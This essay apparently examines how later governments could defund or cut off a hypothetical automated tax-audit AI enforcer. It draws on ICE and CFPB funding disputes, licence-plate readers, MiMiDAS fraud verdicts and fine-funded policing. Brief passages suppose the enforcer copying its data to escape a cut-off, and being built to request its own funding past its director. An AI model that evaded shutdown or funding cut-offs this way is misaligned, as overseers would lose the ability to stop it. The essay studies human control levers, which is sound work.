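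For a tax-audit AI in Europe, the Khan case is more worrying than the Unit 8200 case. Microsoft's decision about Unit 8200 followed its own terms of service, which customers can read in advance. Sanctions can reach any customer of any American company, and a supplier that ignores them commits a crime. An enforcer that rented an American model could lose it over a single audit, and it might not get the seven months that the Pentagon took to replace Anthropic's model.

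### Chip controls and Chinese cameras

Since October 2019, the United States has barred American companies from selling without a licence to Hikvision and Dahua, the largest makers of security cameras, and to several Chinese facial recognition companies. The US government cited their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 92 billion in 2024.

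The most severe cut hit a supplier, Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, which designed the chips in more than half of the world's surveillance cameras. In 2020, new American rules stopped manufacturers such as TSMC from producing for it. Its market share fell from about 60 percent in 2018 to under 4 percent in 2021, according to figures Reuters published in 2023. Other Asian companies filled the gap, because a camera needs only an ordinary chip. By September 2023, HiSilicon was shipping camera chips again, now made in a Chinese factory.

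So the controls reorganised the industry, but the cameras kept working. The controls might do more to hinder a system that reads and reasons about documents, since it needs the advanced AI chips that Washington restricted in October 2022. But the Financial Times estimated in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Washington has also changed its mind more than once about which chips to allow, so a buyer who waits may get what it wants.

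Huawei bought as many chips as it could before the 2020 deadline, but its stockpile ran out, and revenue from its consumer business fell by about half in 2021. The same stockpile would last an enforcer far longer, because an enforcer uses the same chips every day, while a phone maker loses one with every phone it sells.

### Towns that switched off their licence-plate readers

Data cut-offs are now common enough in the United States to show how they work. Flock Safety rents number-plate cameras to thousands of American towns, and police can search plates collected by other forces. In May 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that local officers had run thousands of searches connected with immigration enforcement, some on behalf of federal agents. Austin let its contract lapse at the end of June. Oak Park and Evanston, two Chicago suburbs, cancelled theirs in August. Santa Cruz, California,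 followed in January 2026. Mountain View switched off its cameras weeks later, after finding that federal agencies had searched its data without permission.

Some cities had trouble ending their use of Flock's cameras. Evanston told the company to remove them, but it took most of them down and then put them back up, and the city had to cover them. In Denver, the council unanimously rejected a contract extension in May 2025. The mayor kept the service going by signing a shorter extension for $498,500, just below the $500,000 at which the council has to approve a contract, and extended it again in October at no charge.

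Other places kept the cameras and restricted who could see the data. Illinois forbids its police to share license plate records for immigration enforcement. In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state announced that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection search the state's data anyway, and the company paused its pilot projects with federal agencies. But a federal agent without access could still ask a friendly local officer to run the search, and out-of-state police forces could search for their own reasons.

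Federal enforcement also had other sources of plate data. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has paid since 2018 for a commercial database with billions of plate sightings, many of them from cameras on repossession agents' cars. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the Border Patrol runs its own plate readers, some hidden in ordinary traffic equipment. A town that ended its contract removed its own streets from one database. Nobody has shown that immigration arrests fell as a result, and the overlapping sources would make such an effect hard to detect.

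Tax data is easier to cut off than plate data, because anyone can photograph a car but only banks hold account records. If the successors repealed the banks' duty to report, the tax-audit AI could buy property records or card-spending data from brokers and demand documents in individual cases, but it would miss much of the income it now finds by matching reports.

### Which cut works fastest

The table ranks five levers by how soon the tax-audit AI would feel them, starting from the moment somebody acts.

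| Lever | How soon it bites | Way round it | How easy to evade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Seconds, or days with generators | Its own power plant, or a second site | Hard at one site |
| Cloud | The same day | Another provider | Easy for storage, months for a model |
| Data | Days for a live feed, the next filing season for tax reports | Other agencies, brokers | Easy for location data, hard for bank reports |
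| Money | When the next contract or bill falls due, up to a year | Other accounts, smaller contracts | Hard, unless the executive helps |
| Chips | Years, if it owns its fleet | Stockpiles, resellers, smuggling | Easy at first, very hard in the end |

Deciding to cut an enforcer's supplies usually takes longer than it takes for the cut to work. Microsoft took seven weeks to make a cut that took effect in a day. American towns could end a contract at one council meeting, though several argued for months first. An enforcer with access to the news would use that time to copy its data.

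Cutting the enforcer's budget is the fourth-fastest way to stop it, but it is harder to evade than any faster cut except cutting the power. The enforcer needs money to get around the other cuts, whether by paying a second cloud provider, buying from a data broker or building a stockpile. Successors with a year to spare should therefore cut the budget first. Those who fear that the enforcer is doing serious harm now can't wait for a contract to end, and need the cloud company or the utility to cut off service.

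If the founders bought the chips, their successors have no cloud account to close, and only cutting the power works quickly. Generators can keep the enforcer running for a while, but at 16 megawatts they would burn roughly 100,000 litres of diesel a day, or about three road tankers, and the successors' police could turn the tankers back at the gate.

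## Does money granted outside the annual budget put an enforcer beyond reach?

Successors can cut off the tax-audit AI's money with a budget vote only while it depends on annual funding. Founders who foresee such a vote can grant the enforcer several years of money at once, known as advance funding, or give it a standing income. Two American agencies have recently tested these arrangements. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests, detains and deports immigrants, had years of money in hand when its opponents withheld its annual budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, has a standing income from the Federal Reserve, and in 2025 it came under a president who wanted to get rid of it. A law President Trump signed in July 2025 gave ICE about $75 billion and cut the CFPB's maximum income by almost half.

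### ICE without an annual budget

Congress usually gives ICE about $10 billion a year, so the $75 billion in the 2025 law added about seven and a half years of ordinary funding. Republicans passed the law through reconciliation, which lets budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that annual spending bills need. Bagenstos, the White House budget office's top lawyer under President Biden, said in KIOS's *How a $75 billion windfall from Congress has insulated ICE* that he couldn't think of a comparable grant with so few conditions.

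In January 2026 immigration officers shot and killed two people in Minneapolis. Senate Democrats had enough votes to block the annual budget of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and the Border Patrol. They refused to pass it unless officers stopped wearing masks and got a judge's warrant before entering homes. Republicans wouldn't agree, and funding lapsed on 14 February. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026), the lapse lasted 76 days for most of the department and 116 days for ICE and the Border Patrol.

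ICE and the Border Patrol mostly carried on as usual, partly because the 2025 law included a separate $10 billion fund that the department could spend on almost any activity supporting border security. The administration used it to pay about 70,000 law enforcement staff during this lapse and the 43-day government shutdown of the previous autumn. When that shutdown ended, officials moved the salary costs back to the ordinary budget, which largely refilled the fund before the next lapse. Founders could copy this mechanism. A reserve that pays costs during a lapse and is repaid afterwards can last through any number of lapses, provided each one ends with a law that covers the missed costs.

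The money probably made less difference than it seems, because federal law enforcement officers normally work without pay through a lapse in funding. The department counted immigration enforcement among the work that continued in 2013, when it had no such fund. But that lapse lasted 16 days, and nobody knows how many ICE officers would have stayed for 116 days without pay.

Withholding the budget did more harm to parts of the department that Democrats did not object to. Airport screeners worked unpaid for weeks, the cybersecurity agency sent home about 60 percent of its staff, and the Coast Guard ran up $200 million in bills it couldn't pay. Within ICE, the 2025 law had not covered the investigations branch, and the agency's acting director said the lapse disrupted its work against child exploitation. The commissioner of ICE's sister agency said that, without the extra money, it was struggling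 to pay staff correctly and meet its contracts (Michigan Public, 2026).

By early April President Trump had ordered back pay for the whole department from the same border fund. This helped the screeners and removed much of the pressure to settle. The Congressional Research Service lists whether the fund can legally be used this way as an open question.

### The conditions that disappeared

An annual spending bill contains instructions as well as money. In January, negotiators from both parties published one for Homeland Security. Common Dreams' *'A Surrender to Trump's Lawlessness'* (2026) reported that it would have kept ICE at $10 billion and given its enforcement and removal branch $114 million less than in 2025. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, conceded that the bill left out the broader reforms her party wanted. But Status Kuo's *I Need To Correct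 An Error* quotes a statement in which she warned that ICE would carry on unchanged through a lapse in funding, and that a stopgap bill would "jettison the guardrails we have secured."

She was right about the lapse, and the outcome for the guardrails was even worse than she predicted. In March the Senate passed a budget for the rest of the department, with no money or instructions for ICE or the Border Patrol. Republicans then used reconciliation again. The Senate approved about $70 billion for immigration enforcement by 52 votes to 47, and the House by 214 to 212. The president signed the bill on 10 June.

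ICE's share was $38 billion, more than three times its last annual budget, in lump sums it can spend until the end of September 2029. KPBS's *ICE is now funded through end of Trump's term* (2026) notes that the law didn't require body cameras, though both parties had supported them. The April law for the rest of the department included money for cameras and $20 million for the inspector general to oversee detention centres. Neither law funded the department's own offices that investigate conditions there.

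Democrats rejected a bill with weak conditions, and ICE's new money came with none. Passing the January bill wouldn't have stopped Republicans from adding money through reconciliation later, but its instructions would have applied for the rest of the fiscal year. KIOS reports that a new Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, rolled back some of his predecessor's spending policies, and Democrats credit the shutdown fight for part of that.

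The threat wasn't a bluff. Democrats kept it up for 116 days, but withholding the money didn't starve the agency they were threatening.

John Sandweg, who ran ICE for a time under President Obama, described to KIOS what Congress loses when the agency doesn't depend on annual funding. He said that having to defend ICE's conduct every year was a "tempering influence" and that calls from senior appropriators led to a lot of changes. His account fits Weingast and Moran's theory that agencies obey Congress without first being punished, but Sandweg disapproves of ICE's current methods and may remember the old arrangement too fondly.

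John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, defended the long grant to ICE by saying that Democrats were using the budget process "in a way that was never intended", and that Republicans had "prefunded" the agency for that reason. Senator Ted Cruz proposed funding it for ten years. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress returns with funding for immigration enforcement atop long to-do list*, pointed out that most comparable countries don't have big shutdowns, so the long grant could be seen as a step towards stability. This is a fair argument against lapses in funding, but a law that automatically extended last year's budget would also prevent them, and it would have kept ICE at about $10 billion a year.

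### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. By then ICE will have spent only a small part of its advance money. La Opinión's *Trump tiene $91,000 millones para deportaciones* (2026) reports that the American Immigration Council, which opposes the administration's policy, found $91 billion still uncommitted, with $57.6 billion from the 2025 law and $33.4 billion from the 2026 law. *White House clears ICE to spend $7 billion* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) puts the balance of the 2025 money lower, at about $43.5 billion. Even on that figure, ICE has the equivalent of more than seven years of its ordinary budget left.

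The White House controls how quickly ICE can use the money. In October its budget office, OMB, released about $7 billion from the 2025 law for the current fiscal year and held back another $36.6 billion until next October, although it can release that sooner. Congress had granted the money as a lump sum, but OMB divided the $7 billion into categories, including $3.2 billion for detention and $2 billion for moving and deporting people. ICE needs OMB's permission to shift money between them.

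ICE can sign new contracts with the money until 30 September 2029, about eight months into the next president's term, and can pay the bills on those contracts until 30 September 2034. To commit all $91 billion by the 2029 deadline, it would have to commit about $30 billion a year. It committed about $22 billion in the first 15 months, so some of the money may expire unused. A new president who disliked ICE could also have OMB release nothing more before the deadline. That would be a form of impoundment, which the courts have been slow to stop.

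Detention contracts will last longer than the spending authority. Trickler-McNulty (2026), in *It's Miller Time, and ICE Has a $113 Billion Bar Tab*, explains that ICE's contracts used to commit the government for a short base period, often one year, with options to renew. The prison company GEO Group now has a contract in Tacoma, Washington, with a base term of ten years, and expects similar terms at three more sites. Homeland Security has also spent about $3.15 billion to buy seven detention centres, which cost money to maintain or dispose of even when they are empty. Two days after the election, the head of CoreCivic, another prison company, urged ICE to move quickly on more purchases.

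Detention contracts can guarantee payment for beds that go unused. IBTimes UK's *ICE Pays for 9,733 Empty Detention Beds Daily*, summarising a GAO audit, reports that ICE had promised to pay for 46,688 beds at 64 sites as of April 2026. Over roughly the previous six months, an average of 9,733 beds a day stood empty. ICE officials say the guarantees secure space when demand rises. A later government that wanted to detain fewer people would still have to pay for the beds, or pay to end the contracts.

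The founders of the tax-audit AI could sign a ten-year computing contract for the same reason, but it would be a worse bargain than a prison. If the price of computing fell by 40 percent a year, as it did on average in Zhu's index, a fixed $200 million payment in the tenth year would buy computing worth about $2 million by then. The enforcer would do better to keep the money and rent at each year's price. But a later Congress can cancel uncommitted money, so the founders would have to choose between paying too much and leaving their grant exposed to cancellation.

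### What the new Congress can still do

A law that passed the House by two votes will be very hard to repeal while Trump is president. To repeal it, Congress would need his signature, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. After the elections he said he would welcome the nickname "Mr. Veto", according to NPR's *Democrats won big on issues like immigration* (2026). The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had predicted in June that Democrats could not cut off the money before 2029.

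The New Republic's *Trump Has a Secret ICE Slush Fund* describes two options from the American Immigration Council's report. Democrats could attach a cancellation of the advance grants to a spending bill that Trump wants, or add riders to the Homeland Security budget that ban practices such as arrests without a warrant. Trickler-McNulty writes that such riders could cover all of ICE's money, including the advance grants. Both options need the president's signature and could lead to another shutdown, which ICE can again keep operating through. ICE still asks for annual money, but it could do without it for a while. Lyons (2026), in testimony as its acting director, requested $3.7 billion for detention in 2027.

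Congress can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Scripps News' *Can Democrats deliver on a promise to rein in ICE?* calls investigations the Democrats' most powerful tool, but predicts that the White House will delay them and claim executive privilege. Trickler-McNulty thinks that testifying under oath could discourage misconduct, and that companies signing contracts now should expect to answer for them. Hearings could therefore influence suppliers even if they don't change the agency's behavior.

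The IRS's experience suggests that Johnson was too confident. The agency's 2022 grant was also advance funding, and Congress began to take it back while a president who supported it was still in office. Republicans held only the House, but President Biden signed laws in 2023 and 2024 that cancelled about $21.6 billion of it, because the cuts came with a higher debt limit and a budget for the rest of the government. A veto protects an enforcer only if the president cares more about that enforcer than about the other things in the bill. Trump may care more about deportations than Biden did about tax audits, and he has been willing to accept long shutdowns. But Democrats will hold both chambers.

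### An income through the Federal Reserve

The founders of the CFPB, which Congress created in 2010, wanted to protect it from the industry it would police. The Senate committee behind the law cited the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies. That regulator had depended on annual budgets and struggled against the companies' influence in Congress.

The CFPB's director decides, usually each quarter, how much money the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a cap. The cap was originally 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, or about $823 million by 2025. Unspent money carries over to later years, and the appropriations committees cannot review the transfers.

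Payday lenders challenged the CFPB's funding arrangement and won in a federal appeals court in 2022. They argued that the Constitution requires Congress to control spending by setting the amount itself and granting money for limited periods. The Supreme Court reversed the decision 7–2 in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a particular source of public money for particular purposes, and that the CFPB's funding law met this definition. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that, on this reading, Congress could let the executive draw as much as it liked from a named source forever.

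Under the ruling, founders in the United States could lawfully give the tax-audit AI a similar income, but a later Congress could still change it. In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to set the CFPB's cap at zero. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what reconciliation bills may contain, ruled against them, and the final law reduced the cap to 6.5 percent of the 2009 figure, or about $446 million.

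The bureau's own leadership did more damage than the lower cap. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that the president can dismiss the CFPB's director at will. Trump dismissed the director in February 2025 and soon appointed Russell Vought, who also runs OMB, as acting director. Vought told the staff to stop nearly all work. He also told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already had about $712 million. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees.

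Mick Mulvaney, an acting director in Trump's first term, had also requested no money for one quarter in 2018, when the bureau had $177 million in reserve. The bureau's founders had let the director decide how much to request so that Congress wouldn't control the funding, but they hadn't planned for a director who didn't want the money.

The staff union sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the dismantling in March 2025. An appeals panel ruled for the administration in August. The full appeals court set that ruling aside in December and scheduled a new hearing for February 2026.

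### What counts as earnings

In November 2025, Justice Department lawyers found another legal ground for cutting off the CFPB's funding. The 2010 law tells the Federal Reserve to pay the bureau from its "combined earnings", and they concluded that "earnings" means profit. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, had made the same argument in a newspaper article soon after the 2024 ruling. In 2023 the Federal Reserve received about $164 billion in interest on its bonds and paid out about $281 billion, mostly to banks. Under the lawyers' reading, it had nothing to transfer that year, even though its interest income was about 200 times the CFPB's funding cap.

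Judge Jackson rejected the profit reading on 30 December 2025, and her interpretation seems better. The Federal Reserve had kept paying the bureau after its losses began in 2022. The profit reading would also make the policing of lenders depend on interest rates, and it would be strange for Congress to intend that without saying so. In January 2026 Vought requested $145 million, roughly a third of what the new cap allows in a year, while saying he still disagreed with the ruling.

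At the start of 2026 the bureau still had its income, but only because a judge had made its director ask for it. Founders who draft such a clause could face a similar dispute. If the tax-audit AI were funded from the "earnings" of a bond fund that also had borrowing costs, an official who wanted to shut the AI down could argue that the fund had earned nothing.

### Who held the lever

The table compares the two agencies. Congress gave up its annual vote on funding for both, and the president's officials gained most of the control it lost, with Vought in charge in both cases.

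| | ICE | CFPB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the money | $113 billion from two laws, available until September 2029 | Transfers from the Federal Reserve, up to a yearly cap |
| Can one chamber cut it off by refusing to vote? | No, until the money expires | No |
| What a hostile Congress needs | A new law, with the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers | The same |
| Who decides how much the agency can use | OMB | The director, whom the president can dismiss |
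| What the president wanted | More deportations | A much smaller agency, or none |
| What happened | Operations continued through 116 days without a budget | Most work stopped with about $712 million in hand |

The two outcomes followed the president's wishes, although the money was available in both cases. Disaster relief during the 2026 lapse also depended on officials' choices. The emergency management agency had $9.3 billion at the end of January in a fund that doesn't expire. Earlier administrations had used such balances to keep paying for recovery work during a lapse, but this time Homeland Security announced that it would pay only for immediate disaster response. Money outside the annual budget doesn't help an enforcer if the official in charge of the money declines to spend it.

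These cases come from a single administration that has pushed its control over spending unusually far, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when the president and the enforcer's opponents are on different sides. The years 2023 and 2024 are more useful for that, because a Republican House was hostile to both the IRS and the CFPB while Biden supported both. The IRS lost $21.6 billion of its advance money, but the CFPB kept its income. Negotiators have much more to gain from cancelling a large unspent balance, which counts as savings they can spend elsewhere, than from cutting a formula that produces a few hundred million dollars a year.

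Someone founding an enforcement agency who compared all three of these would probably prefer a modest standing income to a large advance grant, and would try to keep political appointees from deciding whether to request it. But nothing in the American system protects either kind of money from one party that holds both chambers and the presidency. Republicans used reconciliation to fund ICE and to cut the CFPB's cap in the same bill. Democrats had used it to fund the IRS. Debt Dispatch's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Made ICE Shutdown-Proof and Eroded Fiscal Norms* asks what would stop a future Democratic Congress from funding the Department of Education as Republicans funded ICE. Nothing would, and a future Congress could also use reconciliation to cancel ICE's money.

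### An enforcer with no staff to furlough

The tax-audit AI would be much cheaper to fund through a lapse in appropriations than ICE. At $200 million a year, 116 days of computing cost about $64 million. It would need no $10 billion fund and no presidential order on back pay, since only its suppliers would be waiting for money. Unpaid airport screeners put pressure on both parties to settle in 2026, and an automated enforcer would not add to it.

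An automated enforcer could put its money out of Congress's reach much faster than ICE could. ICE used its grants to hire about 12,000 officers and add detention space, which takes time, so most of the money was still uncommitted when voters changed their minds. An enforcer that needs only computing could commit ten years of money on its first day by signing one contract. It would overpay, but the next Congress could cancel only the contract itself, and might have to compensate the supplier.

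Without staff, the enforcer would be easier to close from within. Employees slowed the dismantling of the CFPB because their union could show a judge that its members were about to lose their jobs, and the judge's order protected the bureau's work as well as their salaries. The tax-audit AI has no employees to bring such a case. Its cloud supplier could sue for breach of contract, but would usually get money rather than an order to keep the audits running. An acting director in Vought's position could probably switch the system off within hours.

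The founders might try to prevent that by having the software request its own money every quarter. This would remove the step at which Mulvaney and Vought declined to request funds. But the Federal Reserve, or whoever held the money, would still have to accept the software's request after the agency's director had said not to pay, and the director could order someone to change the software. The founders would then need a law that forbids the change and a court willing to enforce it, roughly the position the CFPB was in by January 2026.

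### Evidence that would settle the question

ICE's records could show how much the advance money mattered. The 2025 law funded its enforcement and removal branch but not its investigations branch, and both went through the same 116-day lapse. Researchers could compare each branch's weekly arrests, travel and payments to contractors before, during and after the lapse. If investigations fell sharply and removals didn't, the advance money kept the removals going. If both held up, the officers' duty to work without pay was probably enough, and the advance money mattered less. The comparison would have to account for staff whom ICE moved from one branch to the other, because the administration was pressing for deportations throughout.

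Three events would test the wider claim. A Democratic Congress may attach a cancellation of ICE's money to a bill that Trump needs in 2027 or 2028. If he signs it, that would show that advance funding protects an enforcer about as poorly as it protected the IRS. The courts may decide whether an agency head can cut off a bureau's income by not requesting it. If they rule that he can, a standing income would be safe only until someone is appointed who won't request it. If the president who takes office in January 2029 opposes ICE's methods, OMB will have until 30 September 2029 to release or withhold whatever is left.

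None of these would involve an automated enforcer. The nearest equivalent would be an agency that, when the next funding lapse begins, is running one AI system on advance money and a similar one on its annual budget. An auditor could then see which system stopped, how soon, and whether anyone outside the agency noticed.

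## How do enforcers behave when they live on the penalties they collect?

ICE and the CFPB both got their money from other institutions. An enforcer that keeps the fines it imposes needs no grant or transfer, but its income depends on people breaking the rules or seeming to. Its founders might like this arrangement because no later legislature would have to vote to fund it. The worry is that an enforcer that depends on fines will find violations even where there are none.

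British speed cameras, a Michigan system that accused people of benefit fraud, American police forces and Chinese traffic police have all been funded in some form by the penalties they collected. The cameras and the Michigan system are most like the tax-audit AI because software did much of the enforcement work.

### Speed cameras that speeders paid for

Fines in Britain normally go to the Treasury. Starting in April 2000, eight areas instead used fines from speed and red-light cameras to pay for running the cameras, according to the *Speed cameras factsheet* from RoSPA, a safety charity. Officials called this netting off. Partnerships of police, highway authorities and magistrates' courts ran the scheme, according to Allsop (2010). It had spread to 38 areas by the time Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues evaluated its first four years in *The national safety camera programme*.

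A partnership could reclaim only its costs, and the Treasury kept the rest of the penalty money. National guidelines also limited what a partnership could gain by restricting most fixed cameras to places with a record of serious crashes, generally at least four fatal or serious collisions per kilometre in three years, and by requiring the cameras to be easy to see.

The early results were good. According to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2004), collisions with injuries at camera sites in the first 24 areas fell by 33 percent beyond the general downward trend, and 32 percent fewer vehicles broke the limit. The government valued the avoided deaths and injuries at £221 million in 2002–03, against a cost of £54 million. The four-year evaluation reported 42 percent fewer people killed or seriously injured and 22 percent fewer injury collisions, according to Local Transport Today's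 *Cameras ‘do save lives’* (2010).

The evaluators conceded that these figures overstated the cameras' benefit. Authorities put cameras where there had recently been many crashes, and some of those places had simply had a run of bad luck and would have improved anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) found some evidence of it at 50 mobile camera sites in and around North Yorkshire. The cameras therefore probably saved fewer people than reported. But the results contain no evidence that fine income led partnerships to place cameras badly, which makes this the clearest case of penalty funding that did no measurable harm.

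Many drivers still thought the cameras were there to make money. In March 2006 the transport secretary, Alistair Darling, announced that 2006/07 would be the last year in which fines paid for the cameras directly (Local Transport Today, *Darling announces end of hypothecation but not necessarily SCPs*, 2006). After that the government gave councils a road safety grant, which they could spend on things other than cameras.

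After netting off ended, councils paid for the cameras and the Treasury got all the fines. When the government cut road safety grants in 2010, Oxfordshire withdrew its camera funding, which *Turning the cameras off* (Bluffield, 2011) puts at about £600,000. That August, 72 fixed and 89 mobile sites stopped working. Under netting off, a council budget cut alone would not have shut them down.

One month into the switch-off, drivers were speeding past Oxfordshire's camera sites nearly three times as often as before, according to *Rise in speeding offences leads to return of Oxfordshire cameras* (McDonnell, 2011). What Car?'s *Speeding up after cameras switch-off* reported smaller increases of 88 and 18 percent from tests at two sites, and the council's leader objected that two sites proved little.

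The casualty figures are harder to interpret. Between August 2010 and January 2011, 18 people died on the county's roads and 179 were seriously injured, according to road.cc. A year earlier the figures were 12 and 160. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a rise in deaths at least that large nearly one time in five. At the fixed camera sites, The Independent reported 62 accidents, up from 60 the year before, and 83 people injured, up from 68. Full Fact's *Speed cameras* (2011) warned against drawing conclusions about cameras from such statistics alone. The switch-off clearly led to more speeding, but six months of data from one county can't show whether it also led to more deaths.

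Oxfordshire resumed using its speed cameras on 1 April 2011. The same day, funding cuts shut down more than 300 cameras elsewhere in Britain, according to Road Safety GB's *‘On-Off’ day for cameras* (2011). Oxfordshire funded its cameras through back-office savings and speed awareness courses, which drivers pay to attend instead of taking a fine and penalty points. Speeders were therefore helping to fund the cameras again, through a fee that bypassed the Treasury. By then, the national rules on where to place cameras were only advisory.

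### Computer verdicts in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, came closer than most systems to being an automated enforcer. From October 2013 it looked for discrepancies in unemployment claims, decided whether the claimant had committed fraud and imposed the penalty. It typically sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a lack of reply as an admission. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, plus interest.

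In August 2015 the agency began to require trained staff to review every potential fraud case. Its first look back at the computer's work covered 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count, for cases in which nobody had appealed:

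| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators halved the reversal rate, but 44 percent is still very high, so the agency's idea of fraud was partly to blame along with its software. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. In one batch of staff-handled cases, only 5 percent of the reversals were cases where the agency found no overpayment, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). MiDAS was better at spotting overpayments than its 93 percent reversal rate suggests, but very bad at judging intent.

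Appeals gave little warning because only about one fraud case in fourteen went through them. Claimants and the agency had resolved 4,955 cases through appeals, and nobody had contested the other 62,784.

Penalties and interest went into a special account, along with payments from employers who were late with their contributions. Gielczyk's *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (2019), written for the legislature, shows that the account's income rose from $13.1 million in fiscal year 2010 to $61 million in 2016, and its balance from $3.1 million in 2011 to $160.1 million in 2018. Some of this growth came before MiDAS, and the House Fiscal Agency's *Contingent Fund Penalty and Interest Transfer to General Fund* (2016) also attributes some of the growth to tougher recovery laws and the clearing of a backlog. Gielczyk says nobody knows how much of the income came from people the state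 had wrongly accused.

The agency's finances don't support the conclusion that it made false accusations to pay its bills. In the two fiscal years when MiDAS issued most of its verdicts, the account took in $77 million and paid out about $2.2 million, because federal money covered most of the agency's running costs. False findings also brought in less money than they appeared to. The agency owed refunds in only 13 percent of that same batch of reversed cases. In the rest, it often owed nothing because it had never collected the penalty.

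A 2015 law let Michigan's legislature spend the penalty account on job training. By 2018 the account was paying $40.9 million a year towards a single training programme, partly replacing ordinary tax money. In 2016 a bill moved another $10 million to the state's general fund. Senator Curtis Hertel proposed an amendment to refund penalties to people who had never had proper notice of the reason for them. It failed by 13 votes to 24, according to the record of *2016 Senate Bill 1008 / Public Act 517* (2016). The Michigan League for Public Policy, which campaigns for low-income families, argued that being able to spend penalties at all creates a perverse incentive to collect as many as possible.

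In December 2017 the legislature voted unanimously to cut the penalties, which were thought to be the highest in the country, according to WKAR's *Michigan Legislature Cuts Fines After Jobless Fraud Fiasco* (2017). But its next budget, for fiscal year 2019, still drew $71.8 million from the account, roughly twice the account's expected income.

People who had lost money waited much longer. An early lawsuit ended in 2017 with an agreement that mostly confirmed changes the agency had already made (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017)). The state also refunded about $21 million. In a second suit, Bauserman, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the claimants in July 2022. The $20 million settlement that followed depended on the legislature appropriating the money (SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To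 Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022)). About 3,200 people shared it (Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*), though Michigan Public notes that many of the wrongly accused weren't eligible for a share. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)), more than eight years after the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone.

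The cause of the false findings is uncertain, but the accounts fit carelessness better than greed. The money probably did harm later, when refunding it would have meant cutting something else.

### Police who keep what they seize

American police can often seize cash or a car they suspect is connected with a crime, even if the owner is never convicted. Many states let them keep most of the proceeds. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) mentions Refugio, a small Texas town on a highway, whose police took in more than three times their annual budget from forfeitures in 2003.

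Police don't always get to keep the money they seize. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004) compared police seizures with county budgets across 48 states in the 1990s. For each extra dollar police seized through a federal programme that returns up to 80 percent to them, the county cut its own police funding the next year by about a dollar or more. Counties with deficits made larger cuts. Most of the money seems to have gone to courts and jails.

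Police responded to how much of the seized money they could actually keep. In five states with detailed records, they seized about $1.14 per resident each year under state law. A state rule that let them keep ten percentage points more was associated with an extra 19 cents per resident, and with another 9 cents where counties left police budgets alone. In those places police also made more drug arrests, and a larger share were for possession rather than sale. According to the paper, New York police in the 1980s set up roadblocks on the southbound side of a motorway, where they could expect buyers with cash, rather than the northbound side, where they could expect sellers with drugs.

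Police budgets tend to rise in mayoral election years, which let Baicker and Jacobson test how budgets affect seizures. An extra dollar per resident in the budget reduced seizures by only about 6 cents. So if a legislature sharply cut a police force's budget, the force would make up very little of the loss by seizing more.

Makowsky and colleagues used data on 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states between 2002 and 2012 to test whether local deficits affected arrests differently where police could keep seized property. In those states, drug and drink-driving arrests of Black and Hispanic people rose with deficits, relative to other states, but arrests of white people for the same offences did not. Deficits had no clear effect on arrests of Black or white people for violent crime, which bring in little money.

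Where police had to hand over seized property, deficits went with fewer drug arrests of Black people. Where police could keep it, the effect of keeping it almost exactly offset the effect of deficits, and arrests hardly changed. These estimates don't support the broader claim that deficits cause more arrests, but forfeiture income does seem to have protected the policing that produced it from budget pressure. The comparison rests on only five states where police could not keep the property.

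Policing for money can benefit the public. In an earlier study of Massachusetts, Makowsky and Stratmann found that towns short of money wrote more traffic tickets, and that the extra tickets reduced accidents.

The practice has been hard to stop. Oregon's voters banned forfeiture without a conviction in 2000, and Nevada's legislature sent most of the larger proceeds to schools. But police in states with strict laws can often process a seizure through the federal programme instead.

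### Cameras for revenue in China

Chinese law requires agencies to hand their fines to the treasury, but local treasuries have often passed some of the money back. In 2021 Chinese media reported that cameras at one confusing motorway fork in Foshan had caught about 620,000 drivers in roughly a year. At 200 yuan each, the fines total more than 120 million yuan. The police changed the road markings after the story spread.

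China's revenue from fines and confiscations rose from about 306 billion yuan in 2019 to about 428 billion in 2022, while land sales, the main source of local revenue, fell sharply towards the end of that period. The fall in land sales plausibly contributed to the rise in fines, but the totals also include a few very large penalties on technology companies, such as Alibaba's 18.2 billion yuan in 2021.

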